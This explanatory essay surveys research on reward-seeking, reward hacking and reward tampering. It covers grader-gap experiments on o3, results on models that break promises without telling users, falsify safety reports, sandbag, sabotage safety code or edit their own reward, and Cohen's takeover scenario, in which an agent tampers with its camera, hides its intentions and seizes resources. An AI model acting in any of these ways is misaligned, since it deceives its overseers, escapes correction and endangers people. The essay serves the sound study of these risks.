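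One answer, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, identifies reward with innate signals set off by things such as rich food, sex and injury. This fits the learning theory well. When a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, it has a positive prediction error, and the sound comes to predict value. The difficulty is that nativism makes science and love mere means to more of these signals, and implies that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Yet we regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem, and can resist it when we think about it.

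On the goal-based view, reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This view gives proper weight to sophisticated aims but doesn't explain how people acquire them. Acquiring a new goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs something to aim at, which the goal was supposed to provide. Wanting to prove a theorem also seems to work quite differently in the mind from responding to sugar.

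De Font-Reaulx's own view, evidentialism, separates the two jobs. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. The comparison is with sight. Light on the retina changes our estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree. Formally, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of every step. The agent keeps a probability $b_t(\theta)$ for each possible θ, given its history so far, and values a state by averaging over them:

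$$\hat V_t(s)=\sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\,V^*_\theta(s)$$

Here $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the best long-run total of basic value available from state $s$ if θ is the true parameter.

A small example shows why such an agent would not wirehead. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that apricots are worth eating. If they are, eating one produces a pleasant signal with probability 0.9, and if they aren't, with probability 0.1. When the agent eats an apricot and gets the signal, Bayes' rule raises its confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. If it instead triggers the signal with a button, its confidence stays at 0.5, because the button produces the signal whether or not apricots are worth eating. The agent gains nothing of value this way unless pressing buttons is valuable in itself. De Font-Reaulx likens a manufactured signal to an optical illusion that we can discount once we know how it works.

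The protection depends on the agent knowing where the signal came from. De Font-Reaulx also considers a simpler learner that feeds each signal straight into the standard prediction-error update. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, its estimates become correct if the signal equals basic value on average at every step. A reward button breaks that condition because it delivers a signal of 1 for something with no basic value. This learner cannot discount the signal, so it would learn to press the button.

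Even the more sophisticated agent fails if its signals systematically mislead it and it has no reason to suspect them. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar, so eating more meals will not correct its estimates. An artificial agent rewarded for wax apricots has the same problem, as Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result would lead us to expect.

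De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and denies that anything in the world has to correspond to it. For example, a man called Kurt might devote his life to holiness even if nothing is holy. This definition works as an explanation of Kurt's behaviour, but it makes it harder to say what his reward signals could be right or wrong about. An artificial agent's reward signals could be right or wrong about its designer's intention, if someone found a way to make the agent treat reward as evidence of that intention. De Font-Reaulx's argument does not show that ordinary training would do this.

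### Rewards measured in the world

Language models typically learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton object that such a model can't discover anything its judges fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences instead. An expert can say whether a cake recipe looks good, but baking the cake and asking the people who eat it is more informative.

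The user would still choose the goal. In this proposal, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might be their exam results. The user's reports of how satisfied they are would gradually adjust how the network selects and combines these measurements, so a small amount of human judgement could guide a large amount of independent learning.

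Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in a reward that can change. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, its reward could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the targets they set for one another when they notice somebody gaming them, but concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act independently for long periods.

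Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that every one of these measurements can be gamed. An agent could raise a step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise without end. It could drug the user to lengthen their sleep and bribe whoever marks the Spanish exam. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to get favourable reports from the user, by force if necessary. The network can adjust how the measurements are combined, but this does not help if every possible combination rewards something dangerous.

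These examples describe what would earn the most reward, but Turner warns against assuming that a trained agent will seek it. An agent rewarded for exam results might come to like teaching Spanish instead. Turner's argument applies least to agents that plan with a model of the world that predicts reward, as Silver and Sutton suggest theirs could. Byrnes doesn't assume perfect maximisation either. He expects an agent to judge its plans by a learned value function, which can depart from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. People who refuse an addictive drug are acting on such learned values, and some alcoholics take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect changing their own reward function. We may approve when people do this, but if an artificial agent did it, the programmer who wrote the original reward function would have lost control of the result.

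The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people could correct the agent in time. Byrnes grants that developers can usually train an agent, see what goes wrong, switch it off and try again, and he expects this to keep working for a while. It stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, by hiding its intentions or copying itself elsewhere. Updating its values afterwards would then be too late. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on gradual correction but contains nothing to stop a capable agent from interfering with that correction.

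Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists. In *Reward Function Design*, he takes human social instincts as a sign of this, since they seem to make most people care about others for their own sake. He urges researchers to work out the principle behind these instincts.

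## Testing language models for reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 model that gave the answer its grader would reward instead of the one its user requested. The user asked for a random odd number, but what looked like a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

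### What counts as reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The degree can vary with the task. In ordinary conversation, a model might respond to how satisfied the user seems, but it might reason about graders when given a programming task that resembles its training exercises.

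A model can hack its reward without seeking it. If training has taught it to skip difficult tests, it may do so out of habit, without considering how it will be graded, much as the boat-racing agent circled its lagoon. A model that does seek reward may do honest work for years because it believes the grader rewards honest work.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or monitoring outside the task's story, as when a model asked to fill in a safety log considers how someone will score it. This differs from reward-seeking, because a model can metagame and then ignore the grader or even act against its preferences. A reward-seeker also has no need to metagame if the task itself describes the grader.

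### Why behaviour and stated motives don't settle it

A model that keeps its promises in every test may want what its developers want, or it may be seeking reward. If the grader rewards keeping promises, both kinds of model will act the same way and earn the same reward. In CoinRun, the remedy was to add levels where the coin was away from the wall. That remedy wouldn't work here because the proxy for the goal is the grader's approval, which differs from the goal only when the grader rewards the wrong thing. Training on those examples would favour the model that seeks reward.

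A model's written reasoning is a useful clue to whether it seeks reward, though Turner listed several innocent reasons why a model might mention reward. A model can also act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, reports that on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

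An obvious experiment is to tell the model in the prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another. When the researchers tried this, some models sided with the user because they took the conflict for a test and concluded that graders would reward that choice. In this experiment, a reward-seeker that reasons this way behaves the same as a model that is loyal to the user.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

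Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model treated as fact before giving it the task. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of articles, memos and training manuals, all written as if a false claim were true. The model under study then trains on these documents as it would on ordinary text, and afterwards it tends to treat the claim as fact.

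The claims concerned trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list in Python with a single line of code, called a comprehension, or item by item in a loop. The documents described which style somebody preferred but never showed a model following that preference, because the model under study could then simply have copied what it read.

At first the researchers gave a model documents about only one party, and the results were useless. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users share the grader's taste.

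So they set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a style $f$ and that another authority D, such as the users, prefers the opposite style, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers written in style $f$. Some invented figures show how the gap works when $f$ is the comprehension.

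| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes comprehensions, whoever wants them | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Mostly follows the grader | 90% | 30% | +60 points |
| Mostly follows the users | 30% | 90% | −60 points |

A model's own preference cancels out because it affects both copies. A difference in percentage points can still mislead near 0% or 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 points, but the odds go from 9 to 1 up to 99 to 1. The researchers therefore used the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of $R/(1-R)$, for most comparisons. With natural logarithms, this difference is 3.04 for the grader-following model in the table and 2.40 for a pair of copies at 99% and 90%.

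The researchers also tried to ensure that models didn't favor the grader merely because more or better documents described its preferences. Each party had 4,600 documents for each preference, about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the totals matched to within about 500 tokens. To check that the result didn't depend on comprehensions, the researchers also tested two other style choices, about quotation marks and the handling of errors. They compared the grader with three rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European regulation that no model had much reason to care about. They also compared these rivals with one another to see whether a model had simply become more responsive to authority in general.

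### A rise during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from successive stages of training. They came from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable, and none had been through safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, and ran them on 14 programming tests.

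Averaged over the tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest relative to each of the other three authorities. The statistical analysis put the probability of an increase at 1.000, to three decimal places, in each case. The gaps between those three authorities changed much less, though the analysis gave a 98% probability that the gap between users and European law had shifted somewhat towards users.

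The increase was clear on short Python exercises but weak or uncertain on longer programming tasks. In one set of tasks built around moral dilemmas, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew. The researchers don't know why. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or may just fail to recall what they read. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar shift toward reward, found with a simpler method. As capabilities training went on, a model gave more weight to hints about reward and less to direct instructions.

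The most serious alternative explanation is that the later checkpoints remembered the implanted facts better. They mentioned those facts more often while reasoning, even when they reasoned at the same length, and a model can't follow a preference it has forgotten. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had recalled the facts correctly. The grader's gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. But on the ten tests added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers, and on several it kept none, so the check relies on a small and unusual sample.

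The researchers found no sign that reasoning length explained the rise, or that the later model was more likely to treat the documents about graders as true than the other documents. A model that is better at programming may also associate questions of style with graders. The researchers haven't yet tested this with cases where the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide.

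### Promises and safety reports

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy was then given a programming job that it could complete only with a certain tool, and a supervisor made it promise never to use that tool.

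| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the late checkpoint followed the grader over what it had read about the leadership's wishes, whether that meant keeping its promise or breaking it. In one transcript, its reasoning included that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and that the grader would run tests, which would fail. It then made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The researchers chose that transcript because it was striking.

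The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did once it believed that the grader rewards completion, so the documents did not corrupt an honest model. It kept its promise more often when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, but it might not do so if it decided that nobody was grading its honesty. A second test, which puts a model under pressure to falsify a safety report, gave the same pattern. The gap in behaviour between the two beliefs was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

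### Checking the measure

The researchers had no independent record of o3's leanings, so they checked their method on models whose leanings they had more reason to know. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method always identified the party each version had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please the user appeared to favour the grader slightly. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers think their training only partly overcame this. That explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient because it attributes the mismatch to the training rather than the method.

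A better check used two open models trained by a different group, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for passing programming tests, and both had learned to alter the tests. For comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version Redwood had trained. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to alter them.

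The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. A small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. The method compares only the authorities that the researchers included, and some other influence, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might outweigh the grader.

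### What models learn from hacking their reward

Redwood's models raise the question of what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. Anthropic had studied this in the 2024 experiment that Turner cites, which Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues describe in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks with flawed rewards. Early tasks rewarded agreeing with the user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last task, which was not used in training, the model could edit the code that calculated its own reward.

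The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. Turner's figure of 8 in 33,000 probably counts only the trials in which it did both. A model that had not been through the series never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Even 45 trials is only about one in 700, which fits Turner's view that models rarely pursue the reward signal. But the model began to do this occasionally after training that had never shown it how. The experiment is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would do the same.

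MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found much broader effects in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because cheating worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

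Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets its cheating. If it is rewarded for cheating that it believes its developers disapprove of, it may learn that it is the sort of model that defies them. Later work has found that this remedy can leave undesirable behaviour of its own.

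Reward-seeking does not always come with such hostility. OpenAI ran some of the same evaluations on the model from the o3 run, which by then often reasoned about reward, and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The model had seldom succeeded in hacking its reward during that part of its training. That may be why the two models turned out so differently, but they differ in too many other ways to be sure.

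### After safety training

OpenAI's study of metagaming compared the late o3 checkpoint with the released model, which had been through safety training. On an impossible programming task, the share of answers with reasoning about oversight barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test with the safety report, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. But in a test where a high score would stop the model's release, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

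The model may have learned to report honestly for its own sake, which would make the second result excellent, or it may still think about the grader without writing it down, which would be much less reassuring. OpenAI could not tell which had happened. Reasoning about the grader was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled.

One way to avoid this problem is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for two models released in 2026 and reported the results in their system cards, the safety-testing documents that developers publish alongside a model. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. For Claude Fable 5, researchers found that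 the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

The last result comes closest to evidence of reward-seeking, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. Højmark and colleagues still class both findings as grader awareness. A model could earn less reward without a representation of the grader simply because the representation helps it understand what the task requires, just as knowing the marking scheme may help a student write a better essay.

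By September 2026, written reasoning was becoming harder to use as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that metagaming increased slightly during training, though this varied between datasets. The card separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure. Another language model makes that judgement by reading the reasoning, and OpenAI says this cannot establish what caused the behaviour. GPT-6 Astra also wrote shorter reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and more often left out the evidence a monitor would need, so a low count might mean only that the model wrote less.

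Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, declined to treat such low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

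This caution has some experimental support. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that models misbehave covertly more often when researchers remove their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers add to it. OpenAI found evidence on the other side when it replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

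Anthropic has seen the same trend as OpenAI. In June 2026, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated, while improving on most measures of alignment.

### Other motives that would pass the same training

Even a perfect measure of the grader gap would not show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, since both follow the grader while it is monitoring them. Once the grader can no longer affect anything else the model cares about, only a model that values approval for its own sake would still seek it.

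Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the range of possible motives is even wider. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. Reward-seeking is plausible because it is one simple goal that leads to high scores everywhere, but other goals have the same advantage. The essay calls models with any of these goals fitness-seekers, because each goal is close to that of being selected by training.

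A model might want a high reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, or it might want a high return only on its current action. Language models usually get one reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, the return on every action then equals that reward, so the two motives produce identical behaviour. Their risks differ because seizing control of anything important would take many actions, and a model that cares only about the present one has less reason to cooperate with its later self. Redwood doesn't find this very comforting, since an action that did gain control of the reward could easily give the earlier ones a high reward in return.

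A third kind of model, an influence-seeker, has the goal of being the model the company deploys. It will earn high rewards in training because low-scoring models don't get deployed, but it would give up reward to avoid being replaced.

Redwood describes an experiment that could distinguish an influence-seeker from a model that wants reward now. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated computer system. A model that cares only about its present reward should set the reward to its maximum, even knowing that the developers will then probably not release it. An influence-seeker should decline the offer. The difference would matter, for example, if a company used one copy of a model to monitor another. A reward-seeker would probably report the other copy's misbehaviour, because reporting earns reward, but an influence-seeker might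 not, because a report could get both copies withdrawn.

The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it has good reason not to, since developers could interrupt it and train the behaviour away. That would make matters worse, because the model might learn to distrust such offers, or training might replace a motive that developers can see with one they can't. Redwood expects competition to push companies to train the behaviour away, because a company that keeps finding misaligned models still wants one it can sell.

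The essay offers arguments but no experiments, and Redwood thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Real models would probably have a mixture of motives. One of the essay's milder possibilities is a model that sincerely wants to help but has learned from training to believe that users want whatever the grader rewards. Such a model might behave better if someone convinced it that this belief was wrong. The documents in Højmark and colleagues' experiments contain this correction, so if the model believed them, it should side with the users and show no gap in the grader's favour.

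## Whether an agent can tell the goal from the signal

Højmark and colleagues could tell o3 directly what its grader would reward and what its users wanted. Most agents that learn from reward have only a record of what they did and what reward they got, and the goal and the signal may always have matched in that record. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a very capable agent with such a record would probably pursue the signal, even if its designers had never rewarded the wrong thing.

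One thought experiment uses a magic box to rule out wrong rewards. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and the number is always right. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope the agent will raise the number by improving the world.

Developers could try simply telling the agent to improve the world. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen said he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that chooses actions to carry it out as intended. Language models now follow written instructions well, but developers train them to do so with ratings and graders, so the judgement still has to reach the model through a signal.

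### Two explanations of the same rewards

The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. The reward could equal the number on the box (the "distal" model, meaning far from the agent) or the number the camera records (the "proximal" model, meaning close to the agent). As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward perfectly.

An agent can test the distal and proximal models against each other with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet marked "1" in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6, the number on the box, and the proximal model predicts 1, the number in front of the camera. The agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model.

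Every version of this experiment would have the same result, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera whatever the box displays. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that learns its goal from observations can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". If it concludes that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, nothing it sees later can contradict that.

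An agent that could reach the wire behind the camera might refute the camera model too by feeding a 1 into the wire, and it could run similar tests all the way to the memory cell that stores the reward. In the apricot room, the distal model is that reward follows apricots on the plate, and the proximal model is that it follows presses of the button. Taping the button down would test between them, as the sheet of paper does in the camera example.

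The agent is right that its reward depends on the camera. The problem is that it chooses actions for the reward they will bring, and Turner doubts that ordinary training will teach an agent to do this.

### Whether the agent would run the test

Cohen's argument has six assumptions, and the first four lead to the experiment. The first is that a very capable agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to spend the early tries finding out what each game rewards.

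Many tasks don't require an agent to tell the goal from the signal. An agent trained for one narrow job can do it well without modeling what earns reward, and the CoinRun agent showed no sign of doing so. Cohen accepts this for narrow jobs. He regards CoinRun as a case of poor hypothesis testing, which a better agent would correct as soon as running to the wall stopped earning reward.

But an agent can correct itself in this way only if it still receives rewards after training, and language models do much useful work without receiving any. Cohen's partial answer is that anything an agent treats as information about its goal can serve as a reward. A chatbot might learn what a user wants from remarks like "perfect, that's great". It could then start pursuing the remarks themselves and interfere with whatever delivers them.

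The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands what information is worth. A short calculation shows what this involves. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, $g$ the extra reward per step it could get by controlling what the camera sees, $N$ the number of steps it cares about, and $c$ the reward it loses by running the test. Without discounting, the test is worth running if

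$$p\,g\,N > c$$

Suppose the box shows 0.6, so that a permanent 1 in front of the camera would add 0.4 reward per step if the proximal model is right, and running the test loses the agent 0.5. An agent that gives the proximal model a probability $p$ of only 0.01 should still run the test if it counts reward over more than 125 steps. If it counts reward over only five steps, it should run the test only if $p$ is above 0.25. If it thinks the distal model is a billion times more likely, its expected gain from five steps of tampering is about two billionths of a unit of reward, so it should not run the test.

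Cohen doesn't think every capable agent must plan like this, and he has designed one that doesn't. This pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any model of the world that fits its experience reasonably well. Blocking the camera is a new kind of action, so if the agent considers enough models, at least one will predict that it ends badly. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it, and in the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The design is theoretical, and Cohen expects agents to meet the second assumption unless someone deliberately builds them not to.

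### A strong preference for the goal

The third assumption is that the agent doesn't start out with an overwhelming preference for the distal model, which means that $p$ in the inequality isn't tiny. Cohen's counterexample is a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game, and I get reward when that computer records a win for me". A rational chess agent would never use a move to test the complicated hypothesis. It would hardly know how to, since its pawn moves would somehow have to send a message to the people watching.

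The chess agent is safe because the rest of the world plays no part in its task. An agent that runs a business or a laboratory has to understand computers, cameras and people to do its job. Once it does, it can represent the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera almost as easily as the hypothesis that reward depends on the box.

As a remedy, one of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But it is hard to convey this to the agent. If the designers press a button to mark a reward as false, the agent can hypothesize that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which fits all the data, including the marked examples. The same problem arises in the argument about labelled pictures of bridges in *Stable Pointers to Value II*.

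The remedy may still help, because it leaves the distal model as simple as it was but adds a clause about the button to the proximal model. Suppose the agent favours simple hypotheses by halving the weight of each one for every additional bit in its description. Ten more bits would then divide $p$ by about 1,000, and in the example above the agent would have to count rewards over some 128,000 steps, up from 125, before the test was worth running. Cohen thought it possible that designers could add enough complications to stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all, and wanted somebody to investigate. It is hard to say how much protection this would give, because nobody can yet measure how many bits a large neural network needs to represent a hypothesis.

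### The price of an experiment

The fourth assumption is that an agent loses little by testing. Cohen finds this very likely, since a brilliant agent in a rich environment should be able to think of an experiment with little downside. He grants that the assumption fails for a myopic agent, one that cares only about its next few rewards, because any experiment takes up a large share of the time that matters to it.

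Another difficulty is that, according to Cohen, people would switch off an agent they caught tampering on a small scale. A visible experiment could therefore lose the agent all its future rewards, which would make $c$ enormous, so the agent would need a test that nobody noticed or minded. It might not have to wait long for evidence, though, since accidents can provide it too. If a visitor once stood in front of the camera, and the agent's reward dropped to 0 while the box still showed 0.6, the agent would already know that its reward depends on what the camera sees rather than on the number the box shows.

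### From seizing the signal to defending it

An agent with a 1 taped in front of its camera already receives the maximum reward at every step, but it still has a reason to act, because something could interrupt the rewards it expects in the future. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short version of the argument for general readers, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as possible causes. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further.

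Say the agent receives one reward per second and is already certain, to within one chance in a million, that it will keep its rewards for the next million years. If a failure would cost it everything, cutting the risk to one in ten million raises its expected total by about 28 million rewards:

$$(10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) \times 3.2\times10^{13} \approx 2.8\times10^{7}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent's entire future is worth at most 100 rewards, and the same improvement adds only 0.00009. The agent would accept the improvement if it had no downside, but would have little reason to take a risk for it. The argument is therefore strongest for agents with very long horizons.

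People find it natural to stop taking precautions once the next one isn't worth the trouble. An agent that only maximises reward stops only if further precautions reduce its reward, and using energy doesn't reduce it. A designer could add a penalty for energy use, but if the penalty arrived through the same camera, it would have no effect once the agent controlled the camera's input.

People need energy too, for example to grow food. The fifth assumption is that the agent's actions give it some way to gain this much power, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. The sixth is that such an agent would beat less capable opponents in a contest it is possible to win. Cohen concludes that if all six assumptions hold, the agent would take the energy that people live on. In the University of Oxford's version of the story, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent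 glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might then eliminate any real person who could take the photograph down.

A designer can try to make the fifth assumption false by limiting what the agent can affect. Cohen proposes sealing it in a room with a human operator. The agent can only display text, and it cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might manipulate the operator into giving it unearned rewards, but it would gain nothing from what the operator did after leaving. However, the agent can then help the world only through what that one person has understood. The designer must also make sure the agent can't delay the end of the period it cares about. Otherwise, an agent that cares about one hour's reward might spend an hour and a half on a plan to break the clock.

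The obvious objection to the sixth assumption is that people would have capable AI systems on their side. Cohen replies that if those systems also maximise reward, the rogue agent can offer to secure maximum reward for them if they don't raise the alarm, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument works against systems that share the rogue agent's flaw, provided they believe the offer. It has no obvious force against systems that are myopic or pessimistic, or that don't maximise reward.

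One of the interviewers also wondered whether the agent would seize power only to avoid being interrupted, in which case an agent with the right goal would do so too. Cohen agreed that an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power to keep the number on the box high. But by assumption the box measures how good the world is, so the agent couldn't raise the number by ruining the world. If the reward instead depended on how satisfied a particular person was, an agent that cared about the satisfaction itself would avoid a takeover that the person would hate.

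### Why the agent wouldn't just change its own code

An agent that can build a defence against comets can surely edit a program. So perhaps it would write the highest possible reward into its own memory and do nothing more, since that is much easier than taking over the world.

Cohen argues that the agent would judge a plan to edit its own code like any other plan, by the reward it expects to follow. If it believes that reward is the number the camera records, editing its code achieves nothing. If it believes that reward is the number in a certain memory cell, setting the cell to its maximum increases reward at first, but the agent can predict that people will find the edit and switch the agent off the next day. The edit increases reward in the long run only if the agent also secures the computer. The agent also wouldn't delete its memories of low reward, because no hypothesis that fits its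 experience predicts more reward from forgetting.

This argument is convincing for an agent that plans far ahead. An agent with a short horizon, or a poor understanding of how people would react, might well edit its reward and stop there, giving its developers a harmless warning. The objection therefore identifies a possible earlier stage, when agents can tamper with their reward but do not yet plan to protect it.

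### An argument for building something else

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this reasoning as part of a case against building highly capable agents. Cohen is a co-author, so the paper isn't independent support. The paper compares the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. When the bear is grown, it realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hand and loses interest in the tricks.

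The paper omits the sheet-of-paper experiment. Developers may watch an agent so closely during training that it never has a chance to tamper with its reward. Later, an agent that understands computers could look back on its training, notice that every success ended with a high number in a particular memory location, and work out that writing to that location would bring the maximum reward at every step, even when it had no request to satisfy. Since people would stop it if they found out, it would also have reason to behave well and hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. A long record of good behaviour would then be poor evidence that the agent was safe.

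Bengio and colleagues call tampering both a kind of goal misgeneralisation and the uniquely correct way for the agent to generalise. Both descriptions can be true, because tampering is wrong by the designers' intention but correct as a prediction of reward. The second description matters only if the agent cares about predicted reward. The paper assumes that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it anticipates, which Turner disputes. Bengio and colleagues prefer a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in it.

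### Rewards that are wrong in some states

Cohen's agent tests what its reward depends on and then pursues whatever it finds. Designers would prefer an agent that treats reward as evidence about the goal and can recognise when that evidence is bad. In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues worked out when an agent can do this.

They start from an ordinary Markov decision process and give it a true reward function $R^*$ that the agent never sees. With their corruption function $C$, which can be different in every state, the agent in state $s$ observes

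$$R(s) = C_s\big(R^*(s)\big)$$

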